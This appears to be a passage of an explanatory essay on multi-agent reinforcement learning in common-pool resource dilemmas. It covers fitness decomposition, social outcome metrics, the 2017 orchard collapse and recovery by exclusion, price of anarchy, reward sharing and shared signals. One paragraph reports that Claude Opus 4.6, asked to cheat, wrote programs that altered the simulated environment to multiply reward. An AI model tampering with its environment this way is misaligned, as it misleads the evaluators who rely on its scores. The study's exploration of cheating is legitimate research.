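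Gardner gives the example of a population in which selfish individuals do better than selfless ones. Selection favours the selfish, which directly raises mean fitness. But everyone then lives among more selfish neighbours, which lowers mean fitness by more than selection raised it.

Suppose an individual's fitness is 11, plus 1 if it is selfish, minus 3 times the selfish share of the population. If half the population is selfish, selfish individuals have a fitness of 10.5, selfless ones have 9.5, and the mean is 10. In the next generation, the selfish share rises to 52.5%. If individuals still had the same mix of neighbours, mean fitness would rise by 0.025, which is the variance in fitness (0.25) divided by the mean. But the extra selfishness lowers everyone's fitness by 0.075, so mean fitness falls by 0.05.

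*How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) describes a milder case, in which a new type has an advantage that shrinks as it becomes more common. The type spreads until it does no better than its rival. Mean fitness rises at first, then falls back to its original level by the time the spread stops. Gordon's fishing fleets lose their surplus in the same way.

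When two species evolve together, each is part of the other's environment. Lively and Wade (2022), in *Host–parasite coevolution*, split the change in a parasite's fitness into two steps, in the same order as the equation for learning agents. They first compare new parasites with old ones among the old hosts, then move the new parasites to the new hosts. Most of the environmental change for each species came from natural selection on the other, and this change sometimes outweighed the species' own gains.

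*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives natural selection and common methods for training neural networks from the same equation. In both settings the improving part is a kind of square, so it can't be negative, while the rest can have either sign. The improving part also predicts which way a population will evolve. In Gardner's example, a mostly selfless population has higher fitness but still evolves towards selfishness, just as the twelve boats keep improving past *z* = 0.5.

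The analogy with selection is imperfect because selection depends on relative success, while a reinforcement learner responds to its own return. A more skilled boat always catches more than its neighbours, since they all fish the same stock. If skippers copied the most successful boat, skill would keep rising past *z* = 12/13, where an improvement lowers even the improver's own long-run catch. A patient learner that tracked its own catch would stop improving at that point.

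Populations also stabilise in a way that a fixed group of agents cannot. Svensson and Connallon note that when crowding limits a population's numbers, its mean fitness eventually returns to the level at which each generation just replaces itself. A group of twelve agents stays the same size however little it harvests, so its returns can stay low indefinitely.

Fisher's theorem is also a mathematical result about the part of the change it isolates, whereas a learning agent can take a bad step because its estimates are noisy. The theorem's biological meaning is still disputed. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, reports that many mathematical geneticists see little point in a partial change, because a population undergoes the total change. The same complaint applies to the own effect, since no boat lands 22.65 tonnes if all twelve improve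 together. Grafen defends the partial change as the natural way to isolate what selection does. Fisher also gave a fuller equation that subtracts terms for environmental deterioration and crowding.

### When the effect cannot occur

When a single agent learns in an otherwise unchanging environment, no other agents can affect its return. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) restates a theorem that, in this case, the agent's expected discounted return never falls if each update is cautious enough. Practical algorithms only approximate the theorem's conditions, so a lone agent's return may still fall at times.

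Nor can all agents lose at once in a game like chess, where one side's loss is the other's gain.

A fully shared reward also removes the conflict. If every boat's reward is the whole fleet's catch, extra skill stops increasing that reward at *z* = 0.5 for any number of boats. Partial sharing helps too. If each of twelve boats values the others' catches at a quarter of its own, the stopping point falls from 0.92 to 0.76 and the total yield rises from 0.071*rK* to 0.181*rK*. Biologists similarly weight relatives' fitness by how closely related they are.

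Even agents that share a reward can lower it by changing their behavior at the same time. Suppose twelve boats share a reward and the fleet is at *z* = 0.4, below the ideal 0.5. Each boat works out that it could close the gap by adding 0.1 on its own. If all twelve do this at once, *z* jumps to 1.6 and the fish die out.

Kuba and colleagues illustrate this problem with two agents whose common reward is the product of their actions. The agents' actions vary randomly around averages of −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. Each update can move an agent's average by at most 1. If only the first agent raises its average by 1, or only the second lowers its average by 1, the expected reward rises to about 0.19. If both make these changes at once, it falls to about −0.56.

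The reward dropped here because the steps were too large. It would not have dropped if each agent had moved by less than 0.5. By contrast, selfish boats at *z* = 0.7 lose however small their steps are. As a remedy, Kuba and colleagues let agents update one after another, each taking account of the updates before its own. They prove that the idealised version of this method never lowers the shared return.

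Agents can avoid a collective loss without having identical rewards. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call a system factored if an agent that raises its own reward never lowers the designer's measure of the whole system's performance. If that measure is the group's total return, better learning by one agent raises the total, although some other agents may still lose.

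The reward also has to cover later effects. Wolpert and Tumer (2011) point out in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* that agents that jointly route current network traffic as efficiently as possible can still do badly over time, because they ignore how their choices affect future traffic. Similarly, fishing boats that shared every catch but considered only the current season would deplete the fish stock.

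Finally, the effect occurs only when each agent's improvement harms the others. If each of the twelve agents had its own fenced orchard, one agent's improvement would not change what the others earned. Improvement can even help others. When Lively and Wade changed their parasites into partners that benefited the host, each species' adaptation raised the other's fitness, sometimes by more than the other's own natural selection did.

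## What do efficiency, equality and sustainability show that returns hide?

An agent's return combines the effects of its own learning and everyone else's. The four social outcome metrics describe the state of the group, but they don't separate these effects.

### The four formulas

Let *N* be the number of agents, *T* the number of steps in an episode, and $R_i$ the undiscounted return of agent *i*. Perolat and colleagues define efficiency *U* and equality *E* as

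$$U=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}R_i\qquad\qquad E=1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_{i}R_i}$$

Efficiency, *U*, is the group's reward per step. (The paper's text describes it as an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps.) If twelve agents collect 100 apples each in 1,000 steps, *U* is 1.2.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality in economics. The double sum adds up the gaps between all pairs of returns. When every agent has 100 apples, there are no gaps and *E* is 1. If one agent has 1,200 apples and the other eleven have none, eleven pairs have a gap of 1,200. The formula counts each pair twice, so the gaps add up to 26,400. Dividing by 2 × 12 × 1,200 gives 0.917, so *E* is 0.083, or one twelfth, the lowest value possible for twelve agents if no return is negative. Efficiency is 1.2 in both cases.

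Sustainability *S* and peace *P* are

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bar t_i\qquad\qquad P=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}n_t$$

Here $\bar t_i$ is the average step at which agent *i* receives a reward, and $n_t$ is the number of agents in play at step *t*. If rewards arrive at an even pace through all 1,000 steps, sustainability is about 500, but it falls to about 250 if they stop at step 500. Peace is 12 if no agent is hit. Each hit takes an agent out of play for 25 steps, so 120 hits remove 3,000 of the 12,000 agent-steps in an episode and lower peace to 9.

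### Different episodes with the same return

Six invented episodes, each with twelve agents and 1,000 steps, show what an average return can conceal.

| Invented episode | Average return | *U* | *E* | *S* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 apples each, at an even pace | 100 | 1.2 | 1 | 500 | 12 |
| 100 apples each, all in the first 600 steps | 100 | 1.2 | 1 | 300 | 12 |
| 700 apples for one agent and about 45 for each other, at an even pace | 100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 500 | 12 |
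| 100 apples each, at an even pace, with three agents always out of play | 100 | 1.2 | 1 | 500 | 9 |
| 50 apples each, at an even pace | 50 | 0.6 | 1 | 500 | 12 |
| 50 apples each, all in the first 250 steps | 50 | 0.6 | 1 | 125 | 12 |

**A high return can come from a shrinking stock.** A group that strips the orchard by step 600 can collect as much as one that harvests steadily to the end, in which case the two differ only in sustainability. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, two methods' group reward peaked early and then fell. Those peaks were about as high as the final level of the study's own, slower method, so the reward curve at that point gave no reason to prefer the slower method. The researchers also plotted the group's reward step by step within a single episode at the end of training. For their own method the line was almost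 straight, so the agents were still finding apples at a steady rate when the episode ended. Such a plot contains the same information as the sustainability measure, in more detail.

A falling return can look like failed training, because clumsy agents and agents that are too quick can both end up with 50 apples each. The clumsy group collects them slowly throughout the episode, while the quick group takes them early and then has nothing left to pick. Efficiency, equality and peace are the same for both groups, but sustainability is 500 for the clumsy group and 125 for the quick one.

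Training can fail in this kind of game. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) used QMIX, a method for learning in teams, to train two agents to harvest a shared tree. The agents drifted to parts of the map without apples, so they raised the reward for an apple from 1 to 10. A higher reward would hardly help agents that already take all the apples.

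A low sustainability value still doesn't prove that agents have become more skilled, because the value would also be low if they ate the apples near their starting points and then got stuck against a wall.

**Very different distributions can have the same average.** Equality distinguishes an even split from a lopsided one, even when the other three metrics are the same. But different distributions can also have the same equality. A group in which six agents have 200 apples each and six have none has an equality of 0.5, and so does the group in which one agent has 700.

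Equality within an episode also does not show whether the same agent wins every time. If twelve agents took turns collecting everything, one per episode, each episode would have an equality of 0.083, although all twelve would have the same total after twelve episodes. Perolat and colleagues therefore followed the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes. Its lead eventually disappeared on a map with four equally rich walled regions, but lasted on a map where one region was richer.

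**The recovered total depended on shutting others out.** Time-outs were behind the recovery of the 2017 harvest, but only the fall in peace pointed to them. Sustainability recovered along with the harvest, so someone who followed only efficiency and sustainability would probably conclude that the agents had learned restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes sustainability in this game as a result of excluding competitors, not of voluntary restraint. Equality would reveal the exclusion only if the same agents were always out of play.

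The peace metric also has gaps. Peace could be high even when one agent keeps all the others out of a region, because an agent guarding the only entrance may rarely need to fire once the others have learned to stay away. Peace was also lower at the start of training, when agents were firing at random, and a reader can't tell from the number alone whether agents fired by accident or as a strategy.

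### Early warning and diagnosis

Efficiency is the average return multiplied by *N* and divided by *T*, so it adds no information to the average return. A plot of the average return would have shown the collapse, because the return fell by more than half. Perolat and colleagues conclude that they could not have detected events such as the collapse without the four metrics and their other analyses, which is too strong for the collapse itself. The better argument for the extra metrics is that they can give a warning before the return falls and help explain the fall afterwards.

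Sustainability fell for hundreds of episodes before the collapse, but this warning is much easier to recognise in hindsight. The orchard starts full, so agents that pick the surplus early in an episode lower their sustainability without necessarily doing any harm. In the twelve-boat fishery, too, the yield kept rising while the first half of the stock disappeared. Perolat and colleagues give no threshold below which sustainability should cause concern.

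*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) provides more direct evidence on diagnosis. In the study, language models wrote Python programs to control ten agents, then revised each program three times. After each attempt, the model received either the average reward alone or the average reward plus the four metrics with short definitions. Both prompts asked for the highest reward per agent.

One of the two games was Cleanup, in which apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent loses a point each time it cleans. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an efficiency of 2.75 with the metrics and 1.79 without them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 1.37 with them and 1.14 without. In the other game, Gathering, the metrics made almost no difference (4.59 compared with 4.58 for Gemini, and 3.53 compared with 3.47 for Claude).

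Gallego attributes the difference to feedback aliasing, his term for opposite mistakes producing the same reward, which happens in Cleanup but not in Gathering. In Cleanup, total reward is low if too few agents clean, because apples don't grow, and also if too many clean, because the reward lost to cleaning adds up. Sustainability is low when there are too few cleaners and equality is low when there are too many, so these metrics show which way to correct the program.

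This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The metrics' definitions may have helped as well as their values, since the model could read in one of them that sustainability was about preserving resources over the episode. Each condition had three runs, and the ranges for Gemini in Cleanup overlap (1.16 to 2.57 without the metrics and 1.44 to 3.49 with them). Neither game tests whether the metrics give early warning of depletion by harvesting. In Gathering, apples come back on a fixed timer however many the agents take.

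The metrics also do little to protect against a program that tampers with the game. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 for ways to cheat, it wrote programs that altered the simulated environment directly, for instance by moving agents onto apples. Some of these attacks multiplied the reward by up to 59 and also improved the social metrics.

### Where sustainability and equality mislead

Sustainability measures the average time at which rewards arrive, which depends only partly on the stock of apples. Suppose all twelve agents stand still for 500 steps and then strip the orchard at an even pace over the next 500. Their sustainability is 750, while a group that harvests steadily and leaves the orchard full of apples scores 500.

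Slow harvesters can also score well on sustainability. In Gallego's Gathering experiments, a simple Q-learning program had the highest average score of all the methods, at 508. The best program written by a language model scored 503 but collected six times as many apples.

Sustainability averages over agents, not apples, so an agent with very few apples counts as much as one with many. If one agent picks 99 apples, at step 100 on average, and another picks a single apple at step 900, sustainability is 500, even though the average apple was picked at step 108.

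For an agent that collects nothing, $\bar t_i$ is undefined. A programmer has to choose how to handle such agents, and the choice can change sustainability a great deal. In the episode where one agent takes all 1,200 apples at an even pace, sustainability is about 500 if the program leaves out the other eleven agents and about 42 if it counts each of them as zero.

A simpler weakness of equality is that it ignores how much there is to share. Twelve agents with one apple each have an equality of 1. In Cleanup, Gallego's hand-written collector never cleaned the river and ended up with almost no apples. Its average equality of 0.61 was still the highest in that game, although its sustainability of 16 did reveal the problem.

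The equality measure stops being meaningful when returns can be negative. If two agents have returns of 10 and −8, their total is 2 and the formula gives −3.5. If the returns are 10 and −12, the total is negative and equality comes out at 6.5, although the agents are even further apart. If the total is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero. Returns are never negative in the 2017 game because no action deducts points, but cleaning and firing both deduct points in Gallego's version of Cleanup. The first programs that Claude wrote for that version averaged −3.06 on equality, ranging from −15.9 to 1.

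### Trading one metric against another

If one group does better than another on every metric, there is no need to weigh the metrics against each other. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) comes close to such a case with two of the measures. It plots the average return of current language models against the Gini coefficient in two games, one of them a version of the apple game. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return in both games and one of the most even distributions. Neither measure tracks how much of the resource was left.

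Algorithms that score higher on one metric often score lower on another, and no formula determines which metric matters more. Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020), in *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, simulated four controllers that draw water from one treatment plant for different parts of society. They compared seven learning algorithms on efficiency, equality and sustainability. When all the controllers cooperated, the NeurComm algorithm had higher efficiency and sustainability than the other algorithms that exchanged messages, but lower equality. The researchers interpreted this as some evidence of better coordination. People in a part of society that received less water might have ranked the algorithms differently.

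They also point out that a system can settle into an inefficient or unequal state without any clear signal that it has failed, as when water still flows through the pipes.

A formula can combine efficiency and equality into a single number by building in the trade-off between them. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) uses α-fairness, a family of totals in which a higher α gives more weight to the agents with the lowest returns. The total is the plain sum of returns when α = 0 and the sum of their logarithms when α = 1, which ranks groups by the product of their returns. If two agents can have either 100 and 20 apples or 55 each, the sum is higher for the unequal split (120 against 110), but the product is higher for the equal one (3,025 against 2,000). The ranking depends on α, so choosing α is still a value judgement.

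Later researchers have mostly kept the metrics separate. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which builds on Gallego's method, still evaluates with all four.

### How far is the group from the best outcome?

None of the four metrics includes a benchmark, so an efficiency of 1.2 could be the most an orchard can yield or only a third of it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, studied Commons Harvest, a later version of the apple game. They found that even when seven agents were trained to share all their rewards, together they collected less than one agent on its own. All seven would have earned more if one had harvested and the other six had stayed away from the apples.

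Game theorists measure the loss from selfish play with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means that selfish play causes no loss.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates the price of anarchy with a classic traffic example. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes an hour multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The second road never takes longer than the first, so every driver chooses it and every trip takes an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average trip would take 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is the ratio of these two times, 60/45, or 4/3. Better learning cannot remove this loss, because no driver can shorten their own trip by switching roads while the others stay put.

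For rewards, the ratio has to be turned upside down, with the best total above the equilibrium total. In the simple fishery with *N* boats it is

$$\frac{(N+1)^2}{4N}$$

The price of anarchy is 1 for a lone boat, about 3.5 for twelve boats (25 tonnes each if they coordinate, against 7 if each acts in its own interest), and about 25 for a hundred.

Few games are this easy to solve. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020) note that computing the price of anarchy is intractable in general, because it requires finding both the best possible outcome and the worst equilibrium. Some simple games have proven limits on the price of anarchy. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested language models in one such game, where agents compete for shares of a fixed capacity and selfish play keeps at least three quarters of the best total.

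The price of anarchy also describes where selfish agents would settle, while the collapse reported in 2017 happened partway through training and later reversed. Gemp and colleagues therefore define a local version that considers only the policies on a straight line between the agents' current policies and their policies after the next learning step. The agents can estimate an upper bound on this local measure as they learn, and use that bound to adjust how much weight they give to each other's losses. A variant replaces the group's total loss with that of its worst-off member.

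*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) proposes a "Price of Learning", which divides the group's expected cost at each moment of training by the lowest possible cost. Researchers could calculate it without finding an equilibrium and plot it as a curve beside the rewards, but they would still have to know or estimate the lowest possible cost.

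Neither ratio measures distribution. Michailidis and colleagues modelled the Amsterdam metro before a new line, after it, and with a planned extension. The price of anarchy at equilibrium was 1 in all three cases, but the gap in average travel cost between commuters from the two sides of the city fell from 27 before the new line to about 14 after it, and to less than 5 with the extension.

### How much would agents have to share?

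The self-interest level measures how strongly a game tempts its players to act against the group. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) introduces it for simple games. Each player keeps a share *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, *s*\*, is the largest share players can keep while cooperation is still the better choice for all of them. With *N* players, it ranges from 1/*N*, where they share everything equally, to 1, where they need not share at all.

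In Ostrom's herder game, each herder earns 10 if both hold back and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Now each herder keeps a share *s* of their own profit or loss and passes the rest to the other. If the second herder holds back, the first gets 10 by holding back too and 11*s* − (1 − *s*), or 12*s* − 1, by overgrazing. Holding back is better if *s* is below 11/12, and the same limit applies if the second herder overgrazes. The herders could therefore keep almost 92% of their own profits and still have no reason to overgraze.

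In a game that unfolds over many steps, researchers have to estimate the self-interest level by training agents. Willis and colleagues began with one agent in Commons Harvest and added others one at a time. The total reward held up with two to four agents but collapsed with five to seven. They then made the seven agents share more and more of their rewards. The average total rose from 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%, and sharing more brought no further improvement. The researchers therefore estimated that the self-interest level was between 0.29 and 0.33. At 0.29, each agent weights its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as that of any other agent.

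These estimates depend on the learning algorithm and come from five training runs, and Willis and colleagues say more runs or longer training could change them slightly. The level also describes the game rather than the condition of a particular group, so it would be the same at episode 100 of the 2017 experiment, when apples were plentiful, as at episode 1,500.

The level can also make a problem look harder than it is. In the twelve-boat fishery, the yield reaches its maximum only if the boats share everything, so *s*\* has its lowest possible value, 1/12. But boats that keep 27% of their own catch get nearly three quarters of the maximum yield.

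### Measuring the stock directly

The simplest way to tell whether agents are using up a resource is to count what remains. In *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024) include this count in a measure of how well a group copes with shocks, such as the sudden loss of some apples. They argue that counting the resources agents consume is not enough.

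Their method compares a run that includes a shock with one that does not. In both runs they track several indicators, including the number of apples and trees left, how equally the agents have eaten, and how hungry they are. For each indicator, the score is

$$J=\frac{t_d+F\,\Delta t_f+G\,\Delta t_r}{t_d+\Delta t_f+\Delta t_r}$$

The shock comes at step $t_d$. $\Delta t_f$ is the time from the shock to the lowest point, and $\Delta t_r$ is the time from that point to the end of the recovery period. *F* is the indicator's total over the decline, divided by its total over the same steps in the run without a shock. *G* is the same ratio for the recovery. A score of 1 means the shock made no difference.

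Suppose the shock comes at step 500, the low point at step 600, and the end at step 1,000. If *F* is 0.6 and *G* is 0.8, the score is (500 + 60 + 320)/1,000, or 0.88. If the shock had come at step 100 and everything after it had gone the same way, the score would have been 0.80. The formula counts the time before the shock as perfect, so a later shock gives a higher score.

The researchers combine the indicators with a harmonic mean, which penalises a low value more than an ordinary average does. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.6. A group can't easily make up for a ruined stock with an equal distribution. (Two later papers from the same group print *F* and *G* as integrals of the ratio over time. Taken literally, that would give an undisturbed group a score far above 1.)

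*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) used the measure to compare groups of people with groups of agents run by GPT-4, an older language model. The two kinds of group had similar levels of equality and ate about equally often. But people left more apples and trees, while the GPT-4 agents tended to use up everything. Metrics based only on consumption would have missed much of this difference.

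To compare the groups, the researchers changed the method and measured each group against a single baseline calculated from all of them. Against its own baseline, a group that strips its orchard with or without a shock would score close to 1, because the shock changes little.

The resilience score also has practical limits. Computing it requires knowing the full state of the environment and when the shock occurs, and the result depends on the choice of indicators. In the 2026 study by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, some agents scored high on resilience by harvesting very little. To avoid choosing such agents, the researchers also considered reward, how much results varied between episodes, and how often someone ate the last apple.

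They then trained four agents on a larger map, with a reward that combined each agent's own apples with a term learned from resilience scores. These agents ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, while agents rewarded only for their own apples did so in 25 of 50. The average resilience scores, 0.89 and 0.81, were not statistically significantly different.

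## What decides whether further learning repairs the damage?

In the 2017 orchard, the harvest began to recover after about 1,500 episodes, with no change to the rules or rewards. The agents had stopped firing the beam while apples were plentiful, but they learned to use it once apples were scarce, because an agent that knocked a rival out of play could pick the apples the rival would have taken. Perolat and colleagues describe how the conflict then spread as agents learned to fire even when apples were more and more abundant.

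With several agents out of play at any moment, fewer were picking apples, so the apples had time to grow back. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose, eventually to slightly above their levels before the collapse. In a video of play after 3,900 episodes, the apples last for the whole episode.

The twelve-boat fishery shows how large this effect can be. At *z* = 0.7, each boat lands 21 tonnes a season. If three boats are stuck in harbour at any time, in rotation, *z* falls to 0.525 and the average catch per boat rises to about 25 tonnes, even counting the time in harbour. But if every boat then becomes a third more skilled, *z* returns to 0.7 and the average catch falls back to 21 tonnes.

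When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, final sustainability was much lower, though Dougherty and colleagues found the opposite in their single trials.

### Recovery by exclusion

In another run, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to stay in a smaller part of the map than the others and to drive them out of it. Within that territory it generally kept a healthy stock of apples, and it collected more per episode than any group of rivals could average outside. The other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. All twelve used the same learning algorithm, but only the one with a territory could leave an apple on the ground without losing it to a rival. This is what we would expect from Gordon's diagnosis of missing property rights.

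Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam again and varied how easily they could keep others out of parts of the map. One map had four walled regions with a single entrance each. A second had the same walls but denser, faster-growing apples in one region. A third had two extra entrances to each region, and a fourth had no interior walls. Returns were more unequal on the maps where exclusion was easier. The first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time.

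Whether the recovery in the main experiment counts as repair depends on whether the damage was the lost harvest or the agents' lack of restraint. The total harvest recovered, but only to slightly more than agents moving at random had gathered thousands of episodes earlier. There is no sign that the agents had learned restraint. They were as quick as before, and without their beams they would probably have stripped the orchard again.

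The recovered group also earned less than it could have. Perolat and colleagues estimated that, late in training, each agent was better off firing no matter what the others did, although the group would have collected the most if seven of the twelve agents had not fired.

The recovery needed no outside help because firing benefited the agent that fired by removing a competitor for nearby apples. Firing slowed the orchard's depletion as a side effect. Selfish learners can find such a move by trial and error. Leaving an apple unpicked is harder to learn this way, because most of the benefit goes to others.

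### When patience is enough

Restraint can be in each agent's own interest if agents care enough about the future and are few enough. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two learning agents in an environment that is either prosperous or degraded. *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) gives the rules. In the prosperous state, each agent earns 1 per step if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other loses 2. Each defector adds 0.1 to the chance that the environment collapses at that step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per step, and the chance of recovery is 0.01 per step whatever they do.

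When the discount factor γ was below 0.7, the agents learned to defect from every starting point. Above 0.85, they always learned to cooperate. In between, the outcome depended on how inclined each agent was to cooperate at the start.

If the other agent cooperates, defecting for one step raises the expected immediate reward by 1.2, after allowing for the risk of collapse at that step. It also lowers the discounted value of expected later rewards by about 0.6 at γ = 0.5 and about 5 at γ = 0.9. Defecting therefore raises the expected return of an impatient agent but lowers that of a patient one.

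Patience is less effective at deterring defection in a large group. In the model's formulas, one agent's effect on the risk of collapse is inversely proportional to the number of agents. With two agents, a single defection from full cooperation stops being advantageous when the discount factor γ reaches about 0.67, close to the 0.7 in the simulations. With twelve agents and the other settings unchanged, γ has to reach about 0.987. With fifty, defection is advantageous at every discount factor.

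An earlier paper by Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), treats the problem more generally. If the collapse is severe and distant enough, concern for the future can turn a tragedy of the commons into a coordination game, or even into one in which cooperation is the better choice whatever others do. But under some conditions, even strong concern for the future is not enough. In large groups, the game changes at a fixed amount of damage per actor, so a group twice as large needs a collapse about twice as bad for the game to change.

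These thresholds do not apply to the apple game, because its rules are different. The effect is in the same direction, though. A discount factor of 0.99 was enough for one agent to preserve a small orchard, but not for twelve agents to preserve a large one.

The two-agent model also suggests that a temporary change can have a lasting effect. Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor while the agents kept learning. The agents switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83. When the researchers then lowered the discount factor, the agents kept cooperating until it reached 0.7. So at 0.75, the agents could be either cooperating or defecting, depending on their history.

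Learning was also slow near this region, taking roughly ten times as long at a discount factor of about 0.75 as at high discount factors. In one example, two runs with almost identical starting points appeared to settle after about 180 steps and stayed there for more than 200 steps, then moved to drastically different strategies. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that a group has finished learning, whether the result so far is good or bad.

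These agents had an easier task than the apple pickers because they could choose "cooperate" directly and learned from errors averaged over all chance events. An agent in the orchard has to work out from noisy experience which movements amount to restraint.

### Larger networks and more exploration

Making learners more capable does not reliably repair the damage either. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two games. In Gathering, the agents collected apples and could tag each other out of play. In Wolfpack, they hunted prey and earned more if both were nearby at the capture. Agents tagged each other more when apples were scarce, as they did in the orchard. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. A plausible reason is that extra capacity helps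 agents learn the harder of the rewarded skills, which is aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

Trying more actions does not always help a group escape a bad outcome. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that exploration broke cooperation in a setting with no resource to deplete. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All 900 used and trained a single Q-network, so they were not independent learners.

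The researchers varied how randomly the agents acted during training, then switched learning off and tested every group with the same small amount of randomness. Groups that had explored more in training cooperated less in the test. Since randomness in the test was the same for every group, the earlier exploration must have affected what the network learned. Its estimates of the value of cooperating and defecting had moved closer together, and it had settled on a stable policy with little cooperation.

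Giving each of ten groups of agents its own network weakened this trend but hardly solved the problem. These agents cooperated so little to begin with that Weng and Lee had to set the threshold for a collapse at 15% cooperation, compared with 55% for the single network.

Giving the network extra information worked better. Its original inputs were only the last moves of an agent and its neighbours, which did not distinguish an early, random phase of training from a later one. Weng and Lee added two inputs, the current level of exploration and the progress through training. With both, cooperation held steady or rose slightly as exploration increased. With the exploration input alone, cooperation eventually fell below its level with the unmodified network.

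### A shared clock

Agents can benefit even from information that has nothing to do with the resource. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, trained up to 64 independent learners in a simulated fishery. At each step, an agent chose how much effort to put into fishing. It could observe its own previous effort and catch, but not the stock size or what the others were doing. The researchers then showed all the agents the same number, which cycled through a fixed sequence like the days of the week.

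Large groups without the signal have trouble avoiding overfishing. When the stock is full, an agent at full effort takes half a unit per step, so 64 agents take 32 units. If the water holds no more than 32, they empty it in one step. If it holds more than about 51, the stock survives even when everyone fishes at full effort, though catches are poor. Between these limits, the agents have to hold back without knowing who else is doing so. In the simulations with 32 or 64 agents, only groups with the signal preserved a stock that full-effort fishing would have destroyed.

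The signal let the agents take turns. In one group of four, two agents fished when the signal was 1 or 3, and the other two when it was 2 or 4. Without the signal, all four fished at every step at about 40% of full effort. In a group of two with a cycle of three numbers, one agent fished on the first number, the other on the second, and neither on the third, which gave the fish time to recover.

Turn-taking keeps agents out of the fishery at certain times, much as the beam kept them out of certain places. But each agent gets a turn, and Danassis and colleagues report that the agents' catches stayed fairly equal.

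The group's total reward was 258% higher with the signal, averaged over the settings compared. A few groups that earned very little without the signal can account for much of that figure, because it is an average of percentage changes, the largest of which was 3,306%. Where fish were abundant, the gain was less than 10%, and learning took 14% longer on average.

The result also depends on the learning algorithm. The agents used proximal policy optimization, which limits how far a policy can change in one update. When Danassis and colleagues used DDPG instead, they found no sustainable policy in any setting, with or without the signal. They suspect that the limit on updates prevented catastrophic mistakes.

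The signal made turn-taking possible for agents that could not otherwise have told whose turn it was. Each agent still kept its own catch, so it still had an incentive to fish out of turn.

### Changing the rewards

Changing the rewards directly changes the temptation. Barfuss and colleagues write that including others' rewards in an agent's own reward clearly promotes cooperation, and a shared reward also promoted cooperation in Guo and colleagues' slow-growing orchard.

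Agents can learn to cooperate without valuing others' rewards for their own sake. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes and colleagues reduced an agent's reward when it earned either more or less than others, and found that this improved cooperation in several games.

In Ostrom's herder game, a dislike of unequal payoffs can sustain restraint, but it doesn't help once both herders overgraze. If one herder overgrazes while the other holds back, they earn 11 and −1, a gap of 12. If each herder loses more than 1/12 of any gap between them, overgrazing alone is worth less than the 10 each earns when both hold back, so a herder whose neighbour holds back will hold back too. But if both overgraze, both earn nothing and there is no gap. A herder who then held back alone would lose 1 and suffer from the inequality as well.

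Aversion to inequality can therefore keep two herders from overgrazing if both already hold back, but it does not by itself get them to stop once both are overgrazing. Sharing enough of the profits does, because the first herder to hold back then gains too.

### Changing the rules for human players

A designer cannot rewrite people's reward functions, but can change the rules by which they receive resources. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, trained a program to do this. In their game, four people draw on a pool that starts at 200 units. Each round, a planner divides some or all of the pool among them. Each player decides how much to return and keeps the rest as earnings. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units, and the game ends if the pool is empty.

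If the planner hands out the whole pool, the players have to return about 71% of it to keep the pool full. Anyone who returns less earns more that round, but the whole group shares the loss.

The researchers first tested three fixed rules with 40 groups each, over 40 rounds:

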